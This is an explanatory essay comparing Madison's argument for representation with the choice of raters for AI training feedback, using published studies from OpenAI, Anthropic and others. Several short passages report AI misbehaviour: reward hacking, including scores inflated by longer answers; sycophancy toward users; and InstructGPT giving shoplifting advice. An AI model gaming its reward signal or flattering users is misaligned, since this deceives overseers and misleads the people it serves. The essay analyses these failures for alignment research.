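# Expert raters or millions of users: Madison's case for representation applied to AI training feedback

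## Madison's filter and the three pools of raters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it because people often recognise a good answer more easily than they can define one. The people who judge the answers are called raters, annotators or labelers. The judgments that shape every user's answers can come from a small team of raters whom the developer hires and instructs, from recruited specialists such as physicians or programmers, or from the millions of people who use the product.

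In Federalist No. 10, published in 1787, James Madison argued that a small elected body could improve the public's views by passing them through its own judgment. He warned in the same paragraph that such a body could also betray the public. The essay defends representation without assuming good representatives, so it is relevant to a training process that depends on the judgment of strangers. The comparison is an analogy, though, and each step needs testing.

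### The argument of Federalist No. 10

Madison published *The Federalist 10* on 22 November 1787 in the New York Daily Advertiser, as part of a series that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay wrote under the pen name Publius to win New York's support for the proposed Constitution. The essay defines a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a shared passion or interest against the rights of other citizens or the permanent interests of the community. People who all want accurate tax tables are not a faction, because their shared aim harms nobody. Someone who calls a group a faction is therefore making a claim about rights or the common good, and may be mistaken.

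Madison considers two ways a government could remove the causes of faction. It could abolish liberty, a remedy he thinks worse than the disease, or it could give all citizens the same opinions, passions and interests, which he thinks impossible. Human reason is fallible, so people who are free to use it reach different conclusions, and self-love then attaches them to those conclusions. Unequal abilities also lead to unequal property, which divides creditors from debtors and landowners from manufacturers. Legislators belong to these groups too, so when they consider a law on private debts, creditors and debtors are judging their own case. Madison does not count on wise leaders to settle such conflicts, since "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm." He concludes that a government can only control the effects of faction.

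A minority faction can obstruct the government and disturb the peace, but the majority can defeat its plans by ordinary vote. A majority faction wins the vote, and popular government then gives it the lawful means to sacrifice everyone else. Madison sees only two ways to prevent this. Something must keep a majority from sharing the same harmful passion at the same time, or keep it from acting together. He holds that a pure democracy, in which a small number of citizens assemble and govern in person, has neither protection, because a common passion soon reaches most of the assembly and meeting in person lets them coordinate.

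Madison says a republic differs from a pure democracy in delegation and in size. Citizens entrust government to a small number of people they elect, which may "refine and enlarge the public views". The representatives may see the country's true interest more clearly than the citizens do, and may be less ready to sacrifice it to temporary or partial concerns. Their decisions may then serve the public good better than those the citizens would make if they assembled themselves. But "the effect may be inverted", because people with factious tempers, local prejudices or sinister designs may win votes through intrigue or corruption and then betray the voters.

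Much of the essay's middle therefore concerns how to get good representatives. Madison argues that even a small republic needs enough representatives to guard against "the cabals of a few", and that even a large one must limit their number to avoid "the confusion of a multitude". Because the number of seats does not grow in step with the population, a large republic has more suitable people to choose from for each seat. Suppose one citizen in a hundred is fit for office. A republic of 10,000 people with 50 seats has two fit candidates per seat, while a republic of a million with 200 seats has fifty. A candidate in the large republic must also win over more voters, so tricks that can win a small district work less well. But Madison admits that a representative with too many electors knows too little about their local circumstances.

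*Federalist No. 55*, a 1788 essay by Madison or, on some accounts, Hamilton, puts numbers on the same idea. It argues that a given power is safer with sixty or seventy people than with six or seven, but not proportionally safer with six or seven hundred. At six or seven thousand the reasoning reverses, because passion displaces reason in very large assemblies.

The other difference is extent, which Madison says "principally" makes factious combinations less dangerous. A larger republic takes in more parties and interests, so a majority is less likely to share a motive for invading other people's rights. If it does share one, its members have more trouble discovering their strength and acting together. Madison also ranks extent above the selection of representatives in his private notes of April 1787, *Vices of the Political System of the United States*. He writes that the great need is a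 government neutral between factions, which he expects from a wide territory with many interests. He treats an electoral process that picks out the "purest and noblest characters" as an auxiliary.

A developer who relies on a few well-chosen raters is relying on delegation, while one who uses a huge and varied public is relying on something closer to extent. Someone who cites Federalist No. 10 in favour of expert raters uses Madison's argument for wise selection but leaves out extent, the protection he trusted more.

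### From a rating to a trained model

A rating changes a model only after several steps, and how those steps treat disagreement bears on both of Madison's worries. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe. The developer takes a model that can already follow instructions and has it write two or more answers to the same prompt. A rater says which is better, sometimes on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", though developers commonly reduce the scale to a plain choice before training. If several raters have judged the same pair, someone must also combine their verdicts, for example by majority rule. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, counts this as a separate step.

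The developer then fits a reward model to these choices. This is usually a language model with its output changed, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If answer A has score $r_A$ and answer B has score $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

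If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives a probability of about 0.73 that a rater picks A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same probability, because only the gap counts. Fitting works in the opposite direction, from choices to scores. For each recorded choice, the reward model receives a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that choice. Here the penalty is about 0.31 if the rater picked A and about 1.31 if the rater picked B. The computer adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty over the whole dataset. If 73 raters in 100 chose A over B, the best-fitting gap for that pair is very close to 1.

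The last step is reinforcement learning. The main model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the main model's parameters to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score is only a stand-in for quality, and a model under strong pressure to raise it can exploit flaws in the score without giving better answers, which is called reward hacking. To counter this, developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

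Some feedback contains no comparison. An ordinary chatbot user sees one answer and may mark it with a thumb or a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, a paper from Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) handled this by training a reward model to predict the probability that an answer would receive a heart. They used that probability in training alongside scores for helpfulness and safety.

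The preferred answer may not be correct, since, as Lambert points out, the rater may have picked the less bad of two wrong answers. The reward model learns the share of raters who chose each answer, so the 27 who preferred B only narrow the gap between A and B. Training still pushes the model towards A for everyone, including people who would have sided with the 27. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) says that Bradley–Terry training can therefore act as a hidden social welfare function, a rule that nobody has openly adopted for combining many people's preferences into one ranking. The survey adds that raters can have an incentive to report their preferences strategically when groups differ. Direct preference optimization, a popular shortcut that trains on the choices without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it also lacks a theory of whose preferences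 count.

Human raters are no longer the only source of such signals. Computers can check many answers in mathematics and programming, and AI models now do much of the judging that people once did. Lambert reports that leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and that outsiders do not know what mix of human and AI judgments went into the latest models. The choice of raters matters most for answers that no automatic check can settle, such as those involving tone, judgment, or what to say to someone who is frightened or wrong.

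### The three pools

A trained annotator team is a small group of paid raters. The developer screens them, partly for agreement with its own staff, and gives them written instructions. OpenAI used such a team for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the recipe above. Coyne quotes OpenAI's researchers as saying that they were "aligning to our preferences". Specialist companies now organise such teams and agree with the developer on long instructions that cover priorities and awkward cases.

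Domain-expert raters have professional knowledge that general raters lack. A physician can tell that a dose is dangerous, and a programmer can see that tidy code will fail. Such experts are scarce, and Lambert notes that developers have to book rating work in mathematics and programming weeks ahead. Experts and trained teams are both curated pools, meaning the developer chooses who is in them.

Mass user feedback comes from people using the product for their own purposes. Han and colleagues argue that expert annotators who follow predefined guidelines may not share everyday users' priorities, so they use those users' reactions instead. But only a small share of users react. On Meta's chatbot, about 0.1% of messages received a heart, and the hearts clustered in companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Millions of users who select themselves in this way may resemble the public no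 better than a hired team does. Neither group is a representative sample, which is drawn at random or matched to the population so that it resembles the people it stands for.

Users also judge answers to their own questions, and often answers about themselves. Madison's remark that no one may be a judge in his own cause, because interest would bias his judgment, applies with some force. A similar question arises with hired raters. Lambert, prompted by the AI researcher John Schulman, lists it as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers to it. The concern is sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

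### What a rating is supposed to do

The best pool depends on what the developer wants from a rating, which developers seldom specify. Coyne distinguishes three roles, which differ clearly when a rater has to decide whether an answer is harmful.

On the extension model, raters extend the designers' own judgment to cases the designers have no time to examine. The right verdict is whatever the designers would have said, so they may overrule any rater they disagree with. On the evidence model, raters supply independent information, so a rater's disagreement gives the designers reason to change their minds. Credentials matter when that information concerns a fact, such as whether a dose is safe. When it concerns what a community believes or values, such as whether people find a word offensive, the natural source is a sample that resembles the community. On the authority model, raters have some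 standing to decide, so the designers have a reason to act on a verdict because of who issued it, even if they think it is wrong.

Being hired does not give a lone contractor authority. Coyne requires that the raters form a random or representative group and that the developer consent to be bound by them; such a group would act as a "mini-legislature". Under extension, a rater who disagrees with the designers has made an error, and it makes sense to drop that rater. Under authority, dropping people for disagreeing removes the independence that gave the group its standing, so Coyne considers mixing extension and authority inconsistent. Evidence and authority, however, are compatible. Coyne borrows the philosopher David Estlund's example of a jury, which deserves obedience both because it tends to find the truth and because of how its members were picked.

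Madison's representatives are in the same position as the jury. He hopes their judgment will be good evidence of the country's true interest, and their authority comes from being elected by citizens. Extension has no counterpart in Federalist No. 10, where Madison never asks representatives to reproduce the opinions of the people who drafted the Constitution. A team may copy its employer's judgment accurately and usefully, but Madison argues for refining the public's views, so his case doesn't directly support refining an employer's.

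### Popular error and factional distortion

Raters can mistrain a model in two ways, which need different remedies. One is popular error, a mistake or bias that most raters share. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose 73 raters in 100 prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one. A developer who hires 10,000 similar people should expect about 7,300 of them to do the same. The fitted gap stays near 1, and the larger dataset only reproduces the mistake more precisely. Developers can't detect the problem from high agreement among raters either, because raters who share a mistake also agree with each other.

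Factional distortion is a shift in what the model learns because one group has more influence than its numbers or its reasons justify. Suppose 10% of a product's users always favour answer A and 40% of the rest do, so 46% favour it overall. If the 10% supply half of all the ratings, A's share of the data rises to 70%, and training pushes the model towards an answer that most users would have rejected. The mix of raters causes this distortion, so a developer can correct it by reweighting the data or recruiting more widely. The definition includes reasons because of Madison's hard case, in which a majority harms a minority without good reason. Counting every rater equally leaves that distortion in place.

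Madison treated the two dangers in separate essays. *The Federalist 63* (1788), which scholars generally attribute to him, defends the Senate partly as a protection for the people against their own "temporary errors and delusions". Here the people are about to harm themselves rather than oppress others, and a steady body of citizens holds them back until reason returns. Hamilton made a similar distinction in *The Federalist 71*, in a paragraph reprinted in the Journal of the American Revolution's *A Bolingbrokean Argument Hidden in Hamilton's Federalist 71* (2022). He grants that the people usually intend the public good but denies that they always reason rightly about the means, surrounded as they are by "parasites and sycophants". Raters who reward confidence fit that description well, because they want the true answer but misjudge the signs of it.

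A large republic protects better against faction than against popular delusion. In the essay on the Senate, Madison concedes that the same size that hinders factions may leave a misled people under the influence of misrepresentations for longer. This is a reason not to simply prefer the biggest pool of raters, since breadth that dilutes a faction may do nothing to correct a shared illusion. The two dangers also overlap in practice. Madison names the "artful misrepresentations of interested men" among the causes of popular delusion, so an organised group may do its damage by persuading honest raters, without casting any ratings of its own.

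### Where the analogy is weakest

Citizens elect Madison's representatives and can replace them. Developers hire raters, who answer to their employer. The users who tap a heart select themselves and answer to nobody. No one the model will serve has voted for either group. This is the widest gap in the analogy, because Madison's argument relies so much on the vote. In *Federalist, no. 55*, he defends a House of only sixty-five members on the ground that the American people would not choose, and "every second year repeat the choice of", people bent on tyranny.

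Madison did not think election was sufficient, which narrows the gap a little. In his notes of April 1787, he writes that people seek office from ambition, personal interest or concern for the public good, and that the first two have proved more common. He doubts that the next election reliably removes selfish representatives, since they can present selfish measures as public-spirited and win again the same way. Other methods of selection might serve some of the same purpose. Coyne points to philosophers who would choose political representatives by lot, and uses their arguments to suggest that a random sample of the public could hold some authority without being elected. Neither a screened team of raters nor a self-selected crowd of users is a random sample.

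Raters also mostly judge alone, whereas representatives debate before they vote. This weakens Madison's case for a small body, since raters who never confer cannot refine one another's views. It also weakens his case against a large one, because the confusion he feared arises when a multitude gathers in one room. In the same notes, he observes that members of popular assemblies join without remorse in acts their consciences would reject if each faced the question separately. Millions of users giving feedback on their own phones are not an assembly, although a social media campaign could bring them into some of the contact that the product does not provide.

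Raters are not elected, and how much that matters depends on their role. A physician who spots a fatal dose does not need a public mandate to be right, so the analogy between raters and Madison's representatives largely holds when ratings serve as evidence of fact. It fails when a developer treats ratings as the public's decision on a contested question, such as whether a chatbot should take sides in a political dispute.

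## The case for a small trained team

The argument for a small team of hired raters is mostly about supervision. A user who taps a heart to rate an answer has read no guidelines and gives no reasons, and the developer has no good way to ask for any. A contractor who rates answers full time can learn a written standard, ask what to do when it doesn't fit a case, and get feedback when a judgment looks wrong. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) say in the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that they kept their team small because this made close communication easier.

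Hired raters will also read things that customers would avoid. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic paid workers to provoke a model into toxic or dangerous replies and to mark the more harmful of two replies at each turn. They warned the workers that the material could be upsetting and invited them to switch to ordinary conversations at any time. Users who seek out such replies would be poor judges of them, since someone who wants advice on shoplifting may well reward the answer that gives it.

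Developers can also get more careful work by paying people. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very good conversations from Upwork freelancers, whom they could pay by the hour, than from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who are paid by the task and hurry. When the researchers tried Amazon's general and international workforce, their spot checks suggested considerably lower quality, though they didn't study this systematically.

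A supervised team also keeps the developer answerable. A company that wrote the rules, picked the raters and kept the right to overrule them can't plausibly blame the raters for the result. Coyne sees this as a reason to have raters extend the designers' judgment, because other arrangements can leave nobody responsible for the harm a model does.

While InstructGPT's raters were producing training data, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. Ouyang and colleagues later wrote that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually follow an instruction even when doing so could cause harm. Asked about stealing from a grocery store, InstructGPT suggested taking small items and switching bar codes. Bai and colleagues reprint that answer, but warn that OpenAI probably picked some of its published examples to show bad behaviour. A reader can trace the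 likely cause of the answer to one line of the instructions and the people who wrote it, which would be impossible if the feedback were several million hearts from users.

### How OpenAI chose and instructed its raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, a company that supplies raters. To select them, the researchers measured how often candidates agreed with them on which passages were sensitive and on how to rank several answers to the same prompt. Candidates also wrote replies to delicate prompts, and the researchers scored these from 1 to 7. Finally, candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and hoped this question would give it a team that covered many groups.

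The researchers used soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on the flagging and ranking tasks and 6 out of 7 on the writing, but they made the final choice based on their overall impression of the anonymised results.

New raters then went through training, received detailed instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The instructions for the final evaluation set a fine-grained standard. For example, if a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, a good answer rejects the premise, and "It's not totally clear" counts as misleading. By this stage OpenAI had reversed its priorities and usually ranked truth and harmlessness above helpfulness. Raters could still prefer the more helpful answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medicine or law. In borderline cases, OpenAI told them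 to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant. It also amended instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent, so the standard could improve over time.

A rater ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons, so 40 people could produce enough data from about 33,000 prompts. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison, so most judgments went into the training data without a vote by the team.

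Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The company accepted at most 200 from each, a small protection against heavy users dominating. Customers supplied only the prompts, so the raters had to guess what they wanted. Ouyang and colleagues admit that these guesses could differ from what users intended. They add that the customers came from a waiting list that had begun with OpenAI employees, which biased the group towards the company's own networks.

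The training worked well by the raters' standards. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it started from, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

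Most of that evidence comes from the people who trained the model. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same raters who trained it, because success shows only that the model fits their judgments. Those judgments may miss what matters, and training rewards a model for exploiting their quirks.

OpenAI hired a second group of raters from the same suppliers, gave them no screening test and used none of their ratings in training. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original team did. The researchers also divided the original raters into five groups and trained each reward model on ratings from four of them. The reward models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out.

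The small gap is good evidence for using a small team, because it suggests that the model had learned more than the quirks of 40 people. It is weaker evidence about the public, because the held-out raters worked for the same suppliers. Ouyang and colleagues say the test doesn't show how the model would do with broader groups of users, or on questions where people disagree about what it should do.

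### Agreement with the employer

The original raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Raters choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time, so this is a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. The figure shows that the raters shared a standard to some degree, but not where they got it. If two raters each matched the researchers on 84% of pairs and erred independently on the rest, they would agree with each other on about 73% of pairs, even if neither contributed any insight of their own.

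OpenAI had selected raters for their agreement with its researchers. Three of its four screening measures depended on the researchers' judgments, so a candidate who saw something the researchers had missed would have scored worse. Ouyang and colleagues say they aligned the model partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and settled the edge cases in the chat room. High agreement within such a team doesn't prove that the team refined anyone's views.

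The unscreened raters agreed with each other more often than the screened ones, at 77.3%. Ouyang and colleagues do not explain the difference, which may come from the particular items each group judged. Still, the result suggests that screening did not make the raters consistent, and that instructions or ordinary shared taste mattered more.

Raters can find their instructions clear and still interpret them differently. OpenAI told its raters to check whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless. Coyne argues that these raters could not know whether to apply company policy, their own convictions or the community's. Yet all 19 raters who answered a satisfaction survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear.

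A disciplined team can also spread its employer's mistakes efficiently. OpenAI told its raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is why InstructGPT hedged on easy questions. The raters probably followed the instruction too closely. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that nobody could predict the result accurately.

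Edmund Burke gave the classic defence of a representative who does not simply follow instructions. In *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol* (November 1774, reprinted by the University of Chicago Press), he told the voters who had just elected him to Parliament that their wishes should have great weight with him and that he must always put their interest before his own. But he refused to give up his conscience or his considered opinion to please them: "Your representative owes you, not his industry only, but his judgment". Political theorists call this kind of representative a trustee, as opposed to a delegate, who carries out the constituents' instructions.

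OpenAI's raters were closer to delegates, but they took their instructions from OpenAI rather than from the people who would use the model. The company itself was closest to a trustee, since it decided what would be good for its users. Unlike those users, Burke's voters could vote him out. According to an editor's note to Burke's speech, he acted against his constituents' wishes on some issues and withdrew from the 1780 election when he saw that he could not win. He then accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, and held it until he retired in 1794. A hired rater's position also depends on a patron's favour.

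### Anthropic's looser team

Bai and colleagues gave their raters something closer to a trustee's freedom. They mostly let workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and they did not filter anyone by agreement. They first invited experienced American workers on Mechanical Turk to talk to the model. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers assessed these workers by the sophistication and variety of their conversations, assuming that people who write well and ask interesting questions also judge answers well. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller dataset with stricter checks.

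Anthropic later relied on a crowd of only about 30 regular workers, fewer than OpenAI had on its screened team, so the two companies differed much more in how they treated their raters than in how many they had. Even the treatment differed only in part, since Anthropic gave workers a page of worked examples and discussed hard cases with the regulars on Slack every day. Coyne thinks those discussions diluted the independent judgment that Anthropic was paying for, though he allows that they may have been a practical necessity.

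Anthropic's researchers and workers agreed on around 63% of about 320 comparisons, a rate Bai and colleagues call poor. The figure is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 72.6%, which measures agreement among raters rather than between raters and researchers. The disagreement could mean that the workers judged badly or that they had views of their own worth learning from.

Some evidence supports each reading. Workers often preferred replies containing web links that did not work, which looks like plain error, since Anthropic had told them that lying isn't helpful and had warned in its longer instructions that the model invents websites. But the largest reward model, trained only on the workers' choices, matched the researchers' judgments slightly more often than the workers did. Fitting one model to many people's judgments may have averaged out their individual mistakes, as a believer in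 the wisdom of crowds would predict. It would not have removed a mistake the workers shared, such as trusting a dead link.

In a quality check that failed, Anthropic's researchers asked workers to review each other's conversations and hoped to use agreement between author and reviewer as a score. Workers who often discussed difficult topics tended to score lower, because choosing between two sophisticated answers is harder. A developer who drops raters for low agreement may therefore lose the people who take on the hardest questions. Neither company reports training the same model once with screened raters and once with unscreened ones, so we can't tell from these papers which method produced better judgments.

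### Who the raters were

Both companies surveyed their raters. OpenAI's percentages come from only 19 of about 40 people, so one more reply could change them by up to five points.

| | OpenAI's team (19 replies) | Anthropic's regular workers (28) | Anthropic's other workers (115) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 44% | 46% | 52% |
| Under 35 | 74% | 46% | 25% |
| 55 or older | 5% | 0% | 16% |
| White | 32% | 68% | 82% |
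| Black | 11% | 4% | 9% |
| University degree | 89% | 71% | 64% |

OpenAI's respondents were mostly young and well educated. 22% came from the Philippines, 22% from Bangladesh and 17% from the United States. Ouyang and colleagues say the team clearly did not represent everyone the model would affect. They note that its members mainly spoke English and that almost all the instructions in the data were in English.

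The screening results suggest that people from different backgrounds can still make similar judgments. OpenAI found people on several continents who agreed with its researchers in California often enough to pass the screening. Their backgrounds may have helped them notice things the researchers would have missed, but the selection process gave them little reason to reflect this in their rankings of answers.

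At Anthropic, the regular workers were younger and more educated than the rest, and none was over 54. Anthropic chose the regulars for their lively conversation, which may have contributed to this. Recruitment may have contributed too, because about half the regulars came from Upwork and none of the other workers did.

### What raters do when principles conflict

A written standard still leaves raters with choices. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, call this discretion, by analogy with judges who weigh one legal principle against another. In their example, a user complains of tiredness and trouble concentrating. Raters might prefer different answers depending on whether they care most about medical accuracy, sending the user to a doctor, or not causing alarm. A judge has to give reasons that a higher court can review, but a rater just picks an answer,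 and the training data doesn't record why.

To measure this latitude, Buyl and colleagues applied 21 principles from an earlier project to two public datasets, the harm-related part of Anthropic's data and a safety dataset called PKU-SafeRLHF. For each principle and each pair of answers, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o which answer, if either, fitted the principle better. At least two principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, either no principle favoured an answer or all those that did favoured the same one. When the principles agreed on an answer, Anthropic's raters still chose the other one 28.9% of the time. The figure for PKU-SafeRLHF was 14.4%.

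Buyl and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, which is too strong, because the raters had never seen the 21 principles. The researchers also counted a pair as a consensus if one principle favoured an answer and the other 20 were neutral, so a rater could go against the consensus by overruling a single principle that GPT-4o considered relevant. As a rater, GPT-4o itself went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, because it was agreeing with its own earlier judgments. An employer that screens raters for agreement with its own labels risks the same circularity.

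When principles conflicted, Anthropic's raters most often sided with rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They usually chose against helpfulness, obedience and free speech, which is unsurprising in data about avoiding harm. They didn't favor any principle every time. Their choices between pairs of principles produced a ranking of values that Anthropic had never given them.

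The question a developer asks raters can change such a ranking considerably. In the second dataset, raters had judged both which answer was better overall and which was safer. Buyl and colleagues worked out an order of priorities from each set of judgments and found that about 32% of pairs of principles swapped places between the two. When they compared the raters' overall judgments with GPT-4o's, about 25% swapped. Changing the question thus shifted the priorities about as much as replacing the people with a model. This supports the small team's defenders on one point, since a developer who works closely with raters can at least tell them how to settle a conflict, as OpenAI did with its rule for trading helpfulness against harm. The study didn't examine OpenAI's data, so it doesn't show how well that rule worked.

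They also found that raters' priorities can get lost later in training. Reward models they trained on Anthropic's data kept the human order of priorities fairly well, with 14% to 21% of pairs reversed. They then used reward models to train two open chat models, Llama-3 and Mistral. Neither ended up closer to the human order than before, with 71% of pairs reversed for Llama-3 and 44% for Mistral. The researchers asked the chat models to choose between answers and did not study the chat models' own writing, so the result may exaggerate the loss. Still, it suggests that choosing a team carefully is not enough to produce a model with the team's values.

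### Written principles and AI graders

If a team's job is to apply its employer's standard, the employer may be able to have a language model do it instead. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, designers write a list of principles and a language model judges which of two answers fits them better. Coyne describes AI feedback as a major new trend. In early studies, it did about as well as or better than human feedback on benchmarks, and it costs much less.

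Lambert notes that leading laboratories do not disclose their mix of human and AI judgments, so it is hard to tell how far AI feedback has replaced hired teams. It gives developers another way to apply a written standard, but they may still use small teams.

Written principles make the designers' judgment easier to hold to account. If the designers publish them, outsiders can read and criticise them without having to infer them from thousands of ratings. But the discretion that raters used to have doesn't disappear. Buyl and colleagues quote Anthropic's explanation that its model draws one principle from the list each time it compares two answers. How a conflict between principles is resolved then depends partly on which one is drawn and partly on how the model interprets it. There is also no contractor to object when a rule makes no sense in a particular case.

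AI graders also favour some principles over others. On Anthropic's data, Buyl and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet reversed the human ranking for about 35% and 37% of pairs of principles, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for about 53%. All three generally ranked democracy, human rights and respect for non-Western views near the top. Developers have since replaced these models, so the exact figures are dated. The models were given only the prompt and the two answers, not the list of principles, so the study does not test how they would apply a written standard. It shows that models asked only for the better answer can favour different principles.

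Coyne suggests that an AI grader's interpretation of the principles comes from the huge body of text it was trained on. The developer gets a blend of how many writers use "harmful" instead of how 40 contractors understand it, though nobody chose those writers to represent anyone. The developer still decides which principles the grader should apply. Most of the deliberate refining now happens when someone drafts the principles, and in the ordinary version of Constitutional AI, that person works for the developer.

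In a variant called Collective Constitutional AI, a group outside the company writes the principles, and its claim to do so rests on how well it represents the public. The grader then extends that group's judgment instead of the company's. In 2022, Bai and colleagues wrote that researchers alone should not decide how deployed models behave. They proposed a different arrangement, in which an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise would produce the comparisons itself and give a wider range of people a say in how it did so. Such an organisation would be much closer to Madison's chosen body than a team of contractors is, because its members would not owe their places to the company whose model they were judging.

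## The case for domain experts

The case for domain experts starts from answers that are right or wrong whatever most people think of them. A developer can teach hired raters its standards, but it can't teach them medicine in a few pages of instructions. If an answer gives the wrong interval between doses of adrenaline during a cardiac arrest, forty careful contractors may all approve it.

Experts also have an advantage when users are badly placed to judge their own conversations. In an example from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a user believes that passing aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones, and the model gently replies that no aircraft can do this. Someone in that state may well prefer a reply that agrees. Such conversations are also rare. OpenAI estimates that about 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis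 or mania. If users gave hearts in those conversations as seldom as they did on Meta's chatbot, about one message in ten million would both show these signs and receive a heart. Psychiatrists regularly see patients like this and can compare a reply with what has helped or harmed other people.

### How expert judgment gets into a model

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors worked on the update that OpenAI described in October 2025. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practised in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal replies to difficult prompts, which a model can learn to imitate. Others analysed the model's replies, rated their safety or advised on policy. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour, which it calls taxonomies, and asked outside experts to review its definitions. It uses the guides to train the model and measure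 the result.

A few hundred clinicians can't read every conversation, so developers look for ways to apply their judgment to conversations they haven't read. The main way is a rubric, a list of things a good answer should do or avoid. OpenAI used rubrics in HealthBench, its 2025 test of health answers. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), another medical test.

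*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reproduces one of these conversations. An emergency physician who sees about 15 cardiac arrests a month asks for the latest guidance on how deep to press the chest, how often to give drugs and when to intubate. The rubric for this question has ten criteria. Each is worth a set number of points, positive for something the answer should contain and negative for something it should avoid.

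If a rubric gives five points for stating the correct dosing interval and deducts six for citing a guideline that does not exist, an answer that does both scores minus one, however authoritative it sounds. A choice between two answers would record only which one the physician preferred, while the rubric also records why, so it leaves less to the unexplained discretion that Buyl and colleagues found in ordinary ratings.

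A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in HealthBench's case, then marks which criteria each answer meets. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that the grader agreed with physicians about as often as physicians agreed with each other, between 55% and 75% of the time.

The total can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, in place of a score from a reward model trained on comparisons. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models on expert-authored clinical reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues in which a model trained this way improved substantially more on HealthBench than models trained on overall ratings. This result is encouraging, but HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so it may favour a model trained on rubrics.

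Language models can also write rubrics, and much more cheaply than experts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, gives two reasons to keep paying experts. In one test, replacing model-written criteria with expert ones made an AI judge about 27% more accurate. In another, models gave inflated scores when they graded answers with rubrics they had written. But expert rubrics are expensive. HealthBench, for example, needed 262 physicians.

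OpenAI has since extended the method in a 2026 successor, *HealthBench Professional*, which tests the kinds of questions that clinicians bring to ChatGPT at work. Three or more physicians wrote and revised each rubric in three phases. *InclusionMed* (2026) gives its size as 525 cases and uses a score adjusted for length by OpenAI's procedure, because longer answers can sway automated graders. Without such a correction, a model in training could raise its score just by writing more, a simple form of reward hacking.

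By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 example answers for OpenAI, according to the company's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026). At that scale, expert feedback is no longer a small supplement to ordinary rating work.

### Results from OpenAI's clinicians

For the October 2025 update, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to difficult conversations and compared the new GPT-5 model with earlier ones. They found that the new model gave 39% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar emergencies. The reduction was 42% for emotional reliance on the chatbot and 52% for suicide and self-harm.

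These figures don't isolate what the clinicians contributed. GPT-5 was newer than GPT-4o and differed from it in many other ways, and OpenAI reports no version trained without expert help. The clinicians also judged replies against a standard that members of their own group had helped shape. OpenAI's researchers had called a similar arrangement "perilous" in 2019.

OpenAI's automated tests showed a larger improvement. On more than 1,000 hard mental health conversations, the share of replies that complied with its guide rose from 27% for the August version of GPT-5 to 92% for the October one, so failures fell by almost 90%. This is only loosely comparable with the clinicians' 39%, because the earlier models and the conversations were different. Still, OpenAI also used the guide in training, so its automated score could improve faster than the replies did.

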